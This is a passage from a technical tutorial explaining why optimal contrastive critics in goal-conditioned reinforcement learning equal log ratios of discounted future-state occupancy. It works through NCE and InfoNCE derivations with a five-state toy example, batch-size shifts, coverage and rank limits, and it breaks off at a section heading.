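# Why optimal contrastive critics equal log ratios of discounted future-state occupancy

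## What are future-state occupancy and a contrastive critic?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a simulated robot, learns from the consequences of its actions. Usually a designer supplies a reward, a number the agent receives at every step, and the agent learns to maximize the total. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the designer instead gives the agent a target state, such as a block being in a tray, and the agent must learn to reach it. One approach is to learn which states tend to follow which actions, then choose the action that makes the target most likely.

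Contrastive methods learn this by training a function, the critic, to tell states that followed a given state and action from states picked at random. With the right sampling scheme, the best possible critic equals the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator, called the discounted future-state occupancy, is how likely the agent is to reach a state from the given state and action, and the denominator is how common that state is overall. Papers that rely on this occupancy define it in several slightly different ways, so the definition needs some care.

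### States, policies and goals

The usual model of an agent and its environment is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These probabilities, called the dynamics, depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

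The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the future loses weight: a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. The Q-function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards r after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ Σ_{t≥0} γ^t r(s_t, a_t) | s_0 = s, a_0 = a ]

A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) takes a goal g, itself a state, as input along with the current state s. The commanded goal is the goal the policy receives while it acts, though the agent may end up in a different state.

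We can check most of what follows by hand in a toy environment with five states. The two starting states, x1 and x2, both lead to a hallway h. At h, action a1 leads to goal g1 and action a2 leads to goal g2. Both goals are absorbing, meaning that an agent that enters one stays there. The discount factor γ is 0.5 throughout.

### Occupancy

To ask which states an agent will reach, one has to specify when. Janner, Mordatch and Levine (2020), in *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction*, describe the choice of a fixed horizon as a trade-off, since a short one makes prediction easy but may carry too little information for a decision, while a long one makes the prediction hard. Occupancy avoids the choice by averaging over every delay, with less weight on longer ones. Write pₖ(g | s, a) for the probability of being in g exactly k steps after taking action a in state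 s, where the policy π picks every action after the first. The discounted future-state occupancy, "occupancy" for short, is

p^π(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_{k≥1} γ^(k−1) pₖ(g | s, a)

The weights are 1 − γ on the next state, (1 − γ)γ on the one after, and so on. They add up to 1 because the series 1 + γ + γ² + … sums to 1/(1 − γ). Occupancy is therefore a probability distribution over states, or a density if the states are continuous.

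An agent at x1 is heading for g1. After one step it is in h, which gets weight 0.5. From the second step onwards it is in g1, which gets the remaining 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. So the occupancy from x1 is 0.5 on h and 0.5 on g1. The agent is certain to pass through h, but the occupancy of h is only 0.5 because occupancy measures the discounted share of time spent in a state, not the chance of ever reaching it.

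The weights are also the probabilities of a geometric distribution, and this is what makes occupancy easy to sample. Suppose that after every step the agent stops with probability 1 − γ and otherwise carries on. The chance that it stops at step k is γ^(k−1)(1 − γ): it must carry on k − 1 times and then stop. Call the stopping time K. The probability that the agent is in g when it stops is

Σ_{k≥1} P(K = k) pₖ(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_{k≥1} γ^(k−1) pₖ(g | s, a)

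which is the occupancy again. Nobody has to stop the agent in reality. Given a recorded run, one picks a state and action from it, draws K, and reads off the state K steps further on. The average delay is 1/(1 − γ), so two steps in the toy example and 100 steps at the more typical γ = 0.99. The tail is long. Janner and colleagues calculate that a model that predicts one step at a time needs a rollout of 299 steps to cover 95 per cent of the weight at γ = 0.99. A sample drawn this way comes without a time stamp, and Janner and colleagues argue that this loses nothing that matters for decisions. The expected discounted reward needs only the occupancy: for a reward that depends on the state reached, the Q-function is the average reward over states sampled from the occupancy, divided by 1 − γ.

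Occupancy also obeys a recursion. Split off the first term of the sum. With weight 1 − γ the sampled state is simply the next state s′. With weight γ it lies further ahead, and then it is a sample from the occupancy of s′ and the next action a′:

p^π(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) p(s′ = g | s, a) + γ E[ p^π(g | s′, a′) ]

where the expectation runs over s′ from the dynamics and a′ from the policy. The two descriptions of occupancy correspond to two ways of learning it. Monte Carlo training takes future states from whole recorded runs, as in the stopping procedure. Temporal-difference training uses the recursion, so it needs only single transitions from s to s′, plus the learner's own current prediction at s′.

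### An indexing trap

*Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach, 2023) uses the definition above, with k starting at 1 and the exponent k − 1, as do Janner and colleagues. Other papers in the same line of work use definitions that differ by one step, which is easy to miss because the formulas look nearly identical.

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced contrastive RL, starts the sum at time 0, so the current state counts as one of its own futures, with weight 1 − γ. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) starts at 1 in its Definition 1 but prints the exponent as k rather than k − 1. The paper states that the factor 1 − γ makes the density integrate to 1, but with those weights it integrates to γ. The three versions give the following results for the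 agent at x1 that is heading for g1.

| First delay | Weight on delay k | Sum of weights | Result from x1 with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 − γ)γ^(k−1) | 1 | 0.5 on h, 0.5 on g1 |
| 0 | (1 − γ)γ^k | 1 | 0.5 on x1, 0.25 on h, 0.25 on g1 |
| 1 | (1 − γ)γ^k | γ | 0.25 on h, 0.25 on g1 |

The C-learning paper is inconsistent here. Besides Definition 1, it contains a sampling formula that starts at delay 0, as in the second row. Its algorithm is based on the recursion given above, which belongs to the first row. We can check this by summing both sides of the recursion over all g. If the total is T, then T = (1 − γ) + γT, so T = 1. The missing factor in Definition 1 looks like a misprint, and it does not affect the method.

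Losing a factor of γ scales every occupancy equally, so it shifts every logarithm by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking of states and actions. Starting at time 0 is a bigger change, because it multiplies the occupancy by γ and then adds weight 1 − γ to the current state. In a discrete environment, this still can't change which action looks best for a given goal, since the added weight doesn't depend on the action. But it does change the distribution the critic learns, and code that samples delays from 0 while also using the recursion will train the critic toward two different targets.

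In continuous spaces, the time-0 version has a further problem, which *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) describes in an appendix. The agent is certain to be at its current state at time 0, so the distribution has a spike of positive probability at a single point and therefore no ordinary density. Starting at time 1 removes this spike but restricts the theory to rewards that depend on the state and not on the action, which is enough for goal-reaching tasks. The dynamics must also have some spread, because if the current state and action determine the next state exactly, there is a spike at that next state instead.

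### Occupancy as a Q-function

Occupancy looks like a prediction and the Q-function looks like a measure of success, but for one particular reward they are the same object. Fix a goal g and pay the agent, at every step, an amount proportional to the probability that the very next state is g:

r_g(s, a) = (1 − γ) p(s′ = g | s, a)

The Q-function for this reward is the expected value of Σ_{t≥0} γ^t (1 − γ) p(s_{t+1} = g | s_t, a_t). Seen from the start, at s and a, the expected value of p(s_{t+1} = g | s_t, a_t) is just the probability of being in g after t + 1 steps. (This is the law of total probability, averaging over where the agent might be at time t.) So

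Q^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥0} γ^t p_{t+1}(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_{k≥1} γ^(k−1) pₖ(g | s, a) = p^π(g | s, a)

where the middle step only renames t + 1 as k. In the toy example, the agent that goes from x1 to g1 earns nothing on its first step and 0.5 on every step after that. The discounted total is 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5, the occupancy of g1 found earlier. The agent goes on earning after it arrives, so the reward favours getting to the goal early and then staying there.

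The identity is Proposition 1 of the contrastive RL paper, whose printed proof contains the one-step error. Eysenbach and colleagues start from the version of occupancy that begins at time 0. When they shift a sum to start at 0 instead of 1, they leave the factor γ^t unchanged, although it should become γ^(t+1). They also need a footnote that adds a term to the first reward, to cover an agent that begins at the goal. With those changes, the right-hand side sums to 2 − γ over all goals instead of 1. The proposition still holds exactly, with no extra term, if the sum starts at k = 1.

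The identity gives a goal-conditioned policy a clear objective, which is to maximize the occupancy of each goal when that goal is the command. Zheng and colleagues define the task this way. Nobody has to design the reward, since it comes from the dynamics. The agent does not have to compute it either, which would require knowing the dynamics, because the reward is used only in the analysis.

A more obvious choice would be an indicator reward, which is 1 when the agent is in the goal state and 0 otherwise. This works well with finitely many states, where the resulting Q-function is occupancy up to scale and the treatment of time 0. It fails in a continuous environment with random dynamics. Suppose a robot moves along a line, and its next position is the one it aimed at plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability that it lands exactly on the goal g is zero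 at every step, so the Q-function is zero for every policy and every action, as Eysenbach and colleagues note in the first remark of their C-learning paper. Even a perfect estimate of this Q-function would therefore give no information about how to reach the goal.

The reward r_g avoids the problem because in a continuous space p(s′ = g | s, a) is a density, which measures probability per unit of length (or area, or volume) around g. For the robot on the line, it is about 4 when the robot aims straight at g and falls towards zero as the aim moves away. Many goal-reaching methods relabel their experience in hindsight, changing the commanded goal in the record to a state that the agent did reach. The resulting Q-values are nonzero, but they are not densities if the episode ends on reaching the goal, although Q-functions are commonly read that way. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that these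 Q-values lie between 0 and 1, whereas a density can exceed 1 and must average 2 on a state space that runs from 0 to ½.

One can also give the reward anywhere inside a small ball around the goal. The Q-function is then a scaled version of the probability of the ball, but this requires choosing a radius and a notion of distance. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) argue in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* that the reward for any single goal is infinitely sparse, but an agent learning to reach arbitrary states has rewards everywhere, because every state it visits is a success for some goal. They use this to construct temporal-difference estimators whose variance stays finite in continuous spaces. Contrastive methods use the same fact when they treat each state reached as a correct answer.

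### The successor representation

*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the idea of describing a state by where it leads. Dayan wanted a learner to generalise what it learns about one state to similar states. For predicting returns, states are similar if they have similar successors. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close on the map but have very different successors. Dayan showed that temporal-difference learning can learn such a representation, and illustrated this on a navigation task.

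In the notation of the reading notes *dayan1993*, the original object is a matrix I + Q + Q² + …, where Q here stands for the matrix of transition probabilities. Its entries count expected visits to each state before the process ends in an absorbing state, and there is no discount factor. Later work usually includes one. The common modern form is

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ_{t≥0} γ^t 1(s_t = s′) | s_0 = s ]

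where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is the expected discounted time that the agent spends in s′ after starting from s. The neuroscience paper *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* uses it in this form, and so do Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, with the first action as an additional input and a finite horizon. Its appeal is that it separates where the agent goes from what the places are worth. Multiply M by a list of rewards, one for each state, and the result is the value of every starting state. If the rewards change, M can stay as it is.

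Occupancy differs from this M in two ways: M includes time 0, and its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1. With the first action added as an input, the exact relation over an infinite horizon is

M(s, a, g) = 1(s = g) + [γ / (1 − γ)] p^π(g | s, a)

From x1, this gives 1 for x1, 0.5 for h and 0.5 for g1. These sum to 2, which is 1/(1 − γ) at γ = 0.5. Janner and colleagues define M from the next step onwards, and their occupancy is (1 − γ)M.

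Dayan's matrix is a table with a separate value for every pair of states. No such table can exist when the states are camera images or joint angles, and a network that outputs a density directly has to make it integrate to 1 over the whole state space. Contrastive methods avoid that requirement by learning to distinguish actual future states from randomly sampled ones.

### The contrastive critic

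A contrastive learner works with pairs. The first half of a pair is the anchor, the current state and action (s, a) from which the prediction starts. The second half is a candidate future state g. A positive is a state that comes from the anchor's own future, which one obtains by drawing a geometric delay and looking that many steps ahead in the run. A negative is a future state that has nothing in particular to do with the anchor. It comes from the marginal, the occupancy averaged over all anchors in the data:

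p(g) = Σ_{(s, a)} p(s, a) p^π(g | s, a)

where p(s, a) is the frequency of each anchor, and an integral replaces the sum if states are continuous. To draw a negative, one can pick a random anchor and sample from its future. In the contrastive RL implementation this costs nothing extra, since the positives of all the other anchors in the same training batch serve as negatives.

The Monte Carlo version of C-learning draws negatives uniformly from the recorded states, leaving out the first state of each run. This matches the marginal if the state frequencies do not change over time, and otherwise only approximates it. A state can occur as an anchor more or less often than it occurs as a future. In the toy example, x1 is an anchor but never a future, because nothing leads back to it.

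The critic f(s, a, g) takes an anchor (s, a) and a candidate g and returns a real number that scores how well g fits as a future of (s, a). Training raises the score on positives and lowers it on negatives. In practice, one neural network usually turns the anchor into a vector φ(s, a), another turns the candidate into a vector ψ(g), and the critic is their inner product. In contrastive learning, "critic" means a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, while in reinforcement learning it means a function that estimates future returns. Eysenbach and colleagues remark in the contrastive RL paper that the two meanings become one in their method. This follows from the identity between occupancy and the Q-function.

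The critic has to capture the occupancy ratio, p^π(g | s, a) / p(g). This ratio is above 1 for states that are more likely from this anchor than in general, and below 1 for states that are less likely.

### Data for the five-state example

The marginal depends on how the data were collected. Suppose every recorded run from x1 was commanded to reach g1 and did, and every run from x2 was commanded to reach g2 and did. There are six possible anchors: x1, x2, h with action a1, h with action a2, g1 and g2. Only h offers a choice of action, so the other anchors need no action label. Assume all six are equally likely.

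| Anchor | Occupancy of h | Occupancy of g1 | Occupancy of g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| h, a1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h, a2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| g1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| g2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal (average) | 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

The zero in the first row, for g2 from x1, results from the commands in the data. The environment does contain a route from x1 to g2. The runs from x1 cover the first half, from x1 to h, and the runs from x2 cover the second, from h to g2. Finding a route by joining pieces of different runs is called stitching. An agent at x1 commanded to reach g2 could take that route and would then have an occupancy of 1/2 on g2, while a policy that ignored the command and chose between the goals with equal probability at h would have 1/4 on each. The values 0, 1/2 and 1/4 are all correct occupancies of g2 from x1, each for a different way of acting at h.

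## Why does the binary loss lead to the log occupancy ratio?

The binary loss, or NCE loss, trains the critic as a classifier that labels one candidate state at a time as a positive or a negative. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the critic's score into the probability of "positive", so a score of 0 means a probability of one half. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer:

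L(f) = −E₊[ log σ(f(s, a, g)) ] − E₋[ log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g))) ]

The anchor comes from the data in both expectations. Under E₊ the state g comes from that anchor's occupancy, and under E₋ it comes from the marginal, independently of the anchor. A positive that gets a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that gets 0.01 adds about 4.6.

### The derivation

Suppose the critic is tabular, so that training can set the score of every triple (s, a, g) without disturbing the others. We can then minimize the loss one triple at a time. Write p⁺ for the occupancy p^π(g | s, a), p⁻ for the marginal p(g), and C for σ(f(s, a, g)). The triple turns up as a positive with frequency p(s, a) p⁺ and as a negative with frequency p(s, a) p⁻, so its share of the loss is

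−p(s, a) [ p⁺ log C + p⁻ log(1 − C) ]

The factor p(s, a) multiplies both terms and has no effect on the best C. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives

p⁺/C − p⁻/(1 − C) = 0, so C = p⁺/(p⁺ + p⁻)

The second derivative, −p⁺/C² − p⁻/(1 − C)², is negative, so this is a maximum of the bracket and the only one. It is also what Bayes' rule gives for the probability that g is a positive when positives and negatives are equally common. To get back to the critic, invert the logistic function, which gives f = log[C/(1 − C)], the log odds. Since 1 − C = p⁻/(p⁺ + p⁻), the sums cancel:

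f*(s, a, g) = log(p⁺/p⁻) = log[ p^π(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

This is the log occupancy ratio. In a continuous space, the same steps work with densities, and the units cancel in the ratio. Losses other than the logarithmic one also work. In *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, Hines and Miles (2026) describe a broad class of classification losses for which the best classifier's odds equal the density ratio.

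The binary loss leaves no free additive constant in the optimal score. If a candidate is exactly as likely from this anchor as in general, its ratio is 1, so its score should be 0 and the classifier should give it a probability of one half. Adding 1 to the score would raise that probability to 0.73, which would increase the loss on negatives more than it reduced the loss on positives. The InfoNCE loss only compares candidates with each other, so it leaves a constant undetermined.

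### Noise-contrastive estimation

The binary loss comes from *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010), which used it for a different problem, fitting statistical models whose formula gives the relative probability of each outcome but not the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing this constant requires integrating over every possible outcome, which is often intractable. Maximum likelihood can't fit it as another parameter, because a larger constant always increases the likelihood of the data. Gutmann and Hyvärinen instead generated artificial noise and trained a logistic classifier to distinguish the data from it. A constant that is too large then increases the loss, because it makes the classifier more likely to mistake noise for data.

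Two years later, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) gave the full theory. With unlimited data and a model free to take any shape, the objective has a single maximum, at the true log density, provided that the noise density is nonzero wherever the data density is. The resulting density integrates to 1, although the objective doesn't impose this as a constraint. Similarly, for the optimal contrastive critic f*, multiplying exp(f*) by p(g) and summing over all g gives the total occupancy from the anchor, which is 1.

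Gutmann and Hyvärinen used noise with a known density, so they could multiply the ratio by that density to recover the density of the data. In contrastive RL, the noise distribution is the marginal p(g), which we can sample from but not evaluate, so the critic gives the ratio but not the occupancy itself. The ratio is enough for choosing actions because p(g) does not depend on the action, so for a given goal the action with the highest ratio also has the highest occupancy. Occupancy is the Q-function for the reward r_g, so exp(f*) is that Q-function divided by p(g). Eysenbach and colleagues state this result as Lemma 4.1 of the contrastive RL paper.

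### The critic in the five-state example

In the five-state example, the optimal critic is the log of the ratio of each occupancy to the marginal (1/6 for h and 5/12 for each goal).

| Anchor | Score of h | Score of g1 | Score of g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 | log 1.2 ≈ 0.18 | −∞ |
| x2 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 | −∞ | log 1.2 ≈ 0.18 |
| h, a1 | −∞ | log 2.4 ≈ 0.88 | −∞ |
| h, a2 | −∞ | −∞ | log 2.4 ≈ 0.88 |

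The anchors g1 and g2 have the same scores as (h, a1) and (h, a2). When the goal is g1, an agent at h correctly chooses action a1, which scores 0.88, over a2, which scores minus infinity.

From x1, the states h and g1 both have an occupancy of one half, but h scores higher because it is rarer in the data. We can therefore compare scores between actions for the same goal, but a higher score for one goal than another does not mean that the agent is more likely to be in that state.

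Minus infinity is the correct score for g2 from x1 for these data, but training never reaches it. When p⁺ is zero, only the negative term of the loss remains, so lowering the score always reduces the loss a little more. A real network ends up with a large negative score that depends on how long it trains and how it generalizes from similar anchors. A very low score can therefore mean that the goal is unreachable, or only that the data contain no path to it from that anchor.

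### More negatives than positives

Training usually involves many more negatives than positives. With k negatives for every positive, all with equal weight, the bracket becomes p⁺ log C + k p⁻ log(1 − C). The best classifier is then C = p⁺/(p⁺ + k p⁻), and the critic is

f*(s, a, g) = log[ p^π(g | s, a) / p(g) ] − log k

Summing the loss over k negatives lowers every score by log k. This shift depends on the negatives' total weight, not their number, so it disappears if the loss averages over them instead. Gutmann and Hyvärinen also avoid the shift, by replacing the logistic function with 1/(1 + k e^(−x)). The classifier then corrects for the extra negatives, so the score is the log ratio itself.

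The code printed in the contrastive RL paper has this shift. It takes a batch of B anchors, each with one future state, and scores every anchor with every state. The scores form a B by B matrix with B positives on the diagonal and B(B − 1) negatives off it. The entries are not independent, since they share states, but this does not change the optimum because the expected loss is a sum over entries. The code applies the binary loss to each entry with equal weight, so k = B − 1.

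At the paper's batch size of 256, the shift is −log 255, or about −5.54. The scores of h and g1 from x1 become −4.44 and −5.36. A candidate with a ratio of 1 now gets a probability of 1/256, which is right, because one pair in 256 is a positive. The classifier gives a candidate a probability above 1/2 only if its ratio exceeds 255. *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) recommends batches of 2,048 for learning robot tasks from recorded data. With the same equal weighting, the shift would be −7.62. Lemma 4.1, which equates the exponentiated critic with the Q-function divided by p(g), applies to the loss with one negative per positive. For the batch code, the right-hand side needs an extra factor of 1/(B − 1).

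The log(B − 1) shift doesn't affect the policy because it is the same for every action, so it changes neither which action scores highest nor the gradient of the score with respect to the action. It does matter in calculations that use the score's value. Recovering the ratio requires adding log(B − 1) to the score before exponentiating. Without this correction, an estimate at B = 256 would be 255 times too small, as would the training weights in a method such as C-learning, which computes them from the estimated ratio. Scores from critics trained with different batch sizes also need correcting before comparison.

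Extra negatives reduce the variance of the estimate, with diminishing returns. In the 2012 paper, Gutmann and Hyvärinen compare their estimator with maximum likelihood when the noise has the same distribution as the data and the model is already normalized. For large samples, their estimator's variance is 1 + 1/k times that of maximum likelihood, where k is the number of noise samples per data point. The variance is therefore twice as large with one noise sample per data point and 1.1 times as large with ten.

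### Where the samples come from

The best critic is log(q⁺/q⁻) for any distribution q⁺ of positives and any distribution q⁻ of negatives, because the derivation never uses the fact that p⁺ is an occupancy. This critic is the log occupancy ratio only if the positives follow the occupancy and the negatives follow the marginal.

Suppose every positive were the next state. In the five-state example, the positive for x1 and x2 would always be h, and the marginal would be 1/3 on each of h, g1 and g2. The score of h from x1 would still be log 3, but the score of g1 would drop from log 1.2 to minus infinity. An agent at x1 would then get no guidance towards a goal two steps away.

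The end of a recorded run causes a smaller version of this problem. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps left in the run, a geometric delay goes past the end with probability 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent. Discarding those draws leaves too many nearby states among the positives, while replacing them with the final state makes that state too common.

Changing the negatives often does less damage. If they come from some fixed distribution q(g) instead of the marginal, the critic becomes log[p^π(g | s, a)/q(g)]. This changes the critic's values but not its ranking of actions, because q(g) is the same for every action. Language researchers deliberately change the negative distribution. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, note that the word2vec software draws negative words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power ¾, which gives somewhat better results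 on some tests of word meaning.

The critic can rank actions incorrectly if the distribution of negatives depends on the action. Suppose the first action has an occupancy of 0.3 on the goal and the second has 0.2. If the goal is drawn as a negative with probability 0.3 for the first action and 0.1 for the second, the ratios are 1 and 2, so the critic ranks the worse action higher.

Removing every negative that the anchor might reach, on the grounds that it is a false negative, would ruin the estimate. The ratio is finite only because some negatives are the same states as the positives. For x1, the only negative left would be g2, so the scores of h and g1 would grow without limit. The critic would then separate reachable states from unreachable ones but would not estimate how likely each one is.

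### Coverage

If the negatives never include a state that the anchor does reach, p⁻ is zero there and p⁺ is not. The loss then keeps falling as the score for that state rises, so no finite score minimizes it. Gutmann and Hyvärinen therefore require the noise density to be nonzero wherever the data density is. In their example of a failure, the data are all positive and the noise is all negative, which makes it impossible to estimate the data density.

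Drawing negatives from the true marginal guarantees coverage for every anchor in a discrete dataset. The marginal averages over all anchors, including (s, a), so p(g) is at least p(s, a) p^π(g | s, a), and the ratio can't exceed 1/p(s, a). In the five-state example, this limit is 6 and the largest ratio is 3. The limit is higher for rarer anchors. In a continuous space, any single anchor has probability zero, so the ratio may have no upper limit.

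*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys three problems that arise when two distributions overlap poorly. In the first, the denominator assigns zero probability to part of the numerator's support, and the ratio does not exist. In the second, the overlap is thin, so the ratio exists but has no upper bound, and estimates converge more slowly. In the third, the distributions lie on different lower-dimensional sets, and there are no densities to divide. Deterministic dynamics come close to the third case, because they put a spike in the occupancy while the marginal may be smooth.

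The survey is mainly about ratios between the probabilities of whole trajectories, which are much harder to estimate than the occupancy ratio. Such a ratio is a product of one-step ratios. If these are independent and each has a mean square of 1.1, the mean square of the product over 100 steps is 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000. The occupancy ratio compares distributions over a single state, so errors do not multiply in this way.

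Thin overlap is still a practical problem for contrastive critics. Suppose an agent's futures from some anchor all fall in a region that holds one part in 100,000 of the marginal. The typical ratio in that region is 100,000, and the right score, before any shift, is about 11.5. With 255 negatives per anchor, a negative lands in the region about once in every 390 batches that contain the anchor. Until that happens, it is hard to tell from the samples whether the ratio is 100,000 or ten million. Chen and colleagues call the extreme form a "density chasm", in which a classifier separates the two distributions almost perfectly and therefore learns little about their ratio. Hines and Miles warn that overlap can hold in principle and still fail in a finite sample, and that the assumption is especially doubtful in high dimensions. Camera images are high-dimensional, so their warning applies to much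 of the robotics work.

### Enough data

The loss is an expectation, and training replaces it with an average over a finite dataset. Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that their estimate converges to the true density as the dataset grows, if the model family contains that density, the noise density is nonzero wherever the data density is, and two technical conditions hold. They also assume independent observations, but successive states in a run are far from independent, so a million recorded steps contain less information than a million independent samples.

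A worse problem arises in a continuous space, where the agent rarely visits exactly the same anchor twice. All the positives for an anchor then come from the one run that contains it. A tabular critic would fit that run perfectly and give minus infinity to every state that occurs only in other runs. This is the correct optimum for the sample but a poor estimate of the occupancy, because a second run from the same anchor could have gone elsewhere. Assuming a tabular critic makes the derivation easy, but a useful critic must share information between similar anchors, so it can't set every score separately.

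Experiments by Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that too much freedom in the network hurts performance. On a simulated drawer task, replacing a small three-layer image encoder with the much larger ResNet-18 cut the success rate from 81 to 28 per cent, and further tests indicated that overfitting was the likely reason. These rates measure the trained policy's performance, so they do not directly show how far the critic was from the true ratio.

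### What an inner product can represent

The usual inner-product critic, f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)·ψ(g), can't produce every set of scores. Suppose both vectors have d components, and the scores form a table with a row for each anchor and a column for each candidate state. This table is the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows, so its rank (the maximum number of linearly independent rows) is at most d. If the table of true log ratios has a higher rank, no choice of φ and ψ can reproduce it, however much data there is.

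Levy and Goldberg worked this out in 2014 for word2vec, which learns a vector for each word by telling the words that appear near it from randomly drawn ones. Its loss is the NCE loss with k negatives. In place of the anchor there is a word w, and in place of the future state a neighbouring word c. They showed that if d is large enough for every inner product to vary freely, the optimum is

w·c = log[ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ] − log k

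The ratio P(w, c)/(P(w)P(c)) equals P(c | w)/P(c), which has the same form as the occupancy ratio. So word2vec approximately factorizes a matrix of log ratios shifted by −log k, and a contrastive critic does the same with anchors and future states in place of words and contexts.

When d is too small, the loss decides where the errors go. Near the optimum, an error of size ε in one score costs about

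½ p(s, a) · [ k p⁺ p⁻ / (p⁺ + k p⁻) ] · ε²

For large k, the bracket is close to p⁺, so errors on frequent futures add more to the loss than errors on rare ones. This matches Levy and Goldberg's description of word2vec as a weighted factorization. In reinforcement learning, the loss gives little weight to errors at states with low occupancy, which include most of the distant goals.

Levy and Goldberg also measured the gap on English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With one negative per positive, word2vec's loss was 31.4 per cent away from its optimum at d = 100 and 7.4 per cent away at d = 1,000. Some of this gap may come from imperfect training rather than the rank. For some language tasks, they also found a large discrepancy between how well the vectors optimized the loss and how well they did on the task.

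A critic with too few dimensions to match the log ratio can still pick the best room for every goal. Suppose a building has 1,000 rooms, all equally common in the data, and an agent spends 90 per cent of its discounted future in its current room and the rest spread evenly over the others. The log ratio is 6.8 for its own room and −2.3 for every other room. The 1,000 by 1,000 table of these scores has rank 1,000, so a critic with d = 256 can't match it. But picking the best room for a given goal takes only two dimensions. If the rooms are spaced around a circle and both vectors for a room point to its place on the circle, the inner product for any goal is highest for the room that contains it. The scores are badly wrong, and they rank the other 999 rooms when those should tie, but the top choice is always right. This is consistent with Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues' finding that lower-dimensional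 representations had higher success rates.

The −log k shift can also take up one of the d dimensions, because a table with the same number in every cell has rank one. Normalizing φ and ψ to length 1, as many image-recognition methods do, would confine every score to between −1 and 1, which can't accommodate a shift of −5.54, let alone the differences between states. Eysenbach and colleagues report in the contrastive RL paper that normalizing the vectors hurt performance. The limited range may be part of the reason, but a learned scaling factor, which can widen the range of normalized scores, hurt performance as well.

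## Why does InfoNCE leave a constant undetermined, and when does that matter?

The InfoNCE loss, or softmax loss, sets the critic a multiple-choice question. For each anchor, we draw one positive from its occupancy and B − 1 negatives from the marginal, then shuffle them. The critic scores all B candidates, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

q_i = exp f(s, a, g_i) / Σ_j exp f(s, a, g_j)

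The loss is the average of −log q_i, where i is the true positive. A critic that scores every candidate equally has a loss of log B, about 5.55 for a batch of 256. Adding the same number to all of an anchor's B scores multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. No amount of data can determine that number, which may differ between anchors.

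### The derivation

Before we look at the candidates, each is equally likely to be the positive. If candidate i is the positive, the probability of drawing this particular set is p^π(g_i | s, a) times the product of p(g_j) over all the others. Write r_i for the occupancy ratio p^π(g_i | s, a)/p(g_i). The probability of the set then equals r_i times the product of p(g_j) over all B candidates, including i. That product is the same whichever candidate is the positive, so it cancels in Bayes' rule:

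P(i is the positive | s, a, g_1, …, g_B) = r_i / Σ_j r_j

For a given set of candidates, the expected loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the softmax probabilities, which is smallest when the two agree. A tabular critic can make them agree for every set at once. Dividing the equation for candidate i by the one for candidate j gives exp(f_i − f_j) = r_i/r_j, or

f_i − log r_i = f_j − log r_j

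The gap between the score and the log ratio is thus the same for every candidate, so it can depend only on the anchor. Call it c(s, a). The best critics are

f*(s, a, g) = log[ p^π(g | s, a) / p(g) ] + c(s, a)

and every choice of the function c gives the same minimum loss.

Eysenbach and colleagues state this result in an appendix, where they derive an InfoNCE version of contrastive RL. They credit it to earlier work, including *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), from which they take the InfoNCE objective, and *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole and colleagues, 2019). They write the free function in the denominator of the ratio, so their c(s, a) is exp(−c(s, a)) in the notation here.

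We can check the derivation on the five-state example. Take the anchor x1 and the two candidates h and g1, with ratios of 3 and 1.2. The formula gives h a probability of 3/4.2, or 5/7. The chance of drawing h as the positive and g1 as the negative is 1/2 × 5/12 = 5/24, and the chance of the reverse is 1/2 × 1/6 = 2/24. The odds are 5 to 2, which matches the formula. Two candidates are enough to fix every difference between scores, so the optimum doesn't depend on the batch size. By contrast, the summed binary loss shifts every score by −log k.

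### How the constant can reverse a choice

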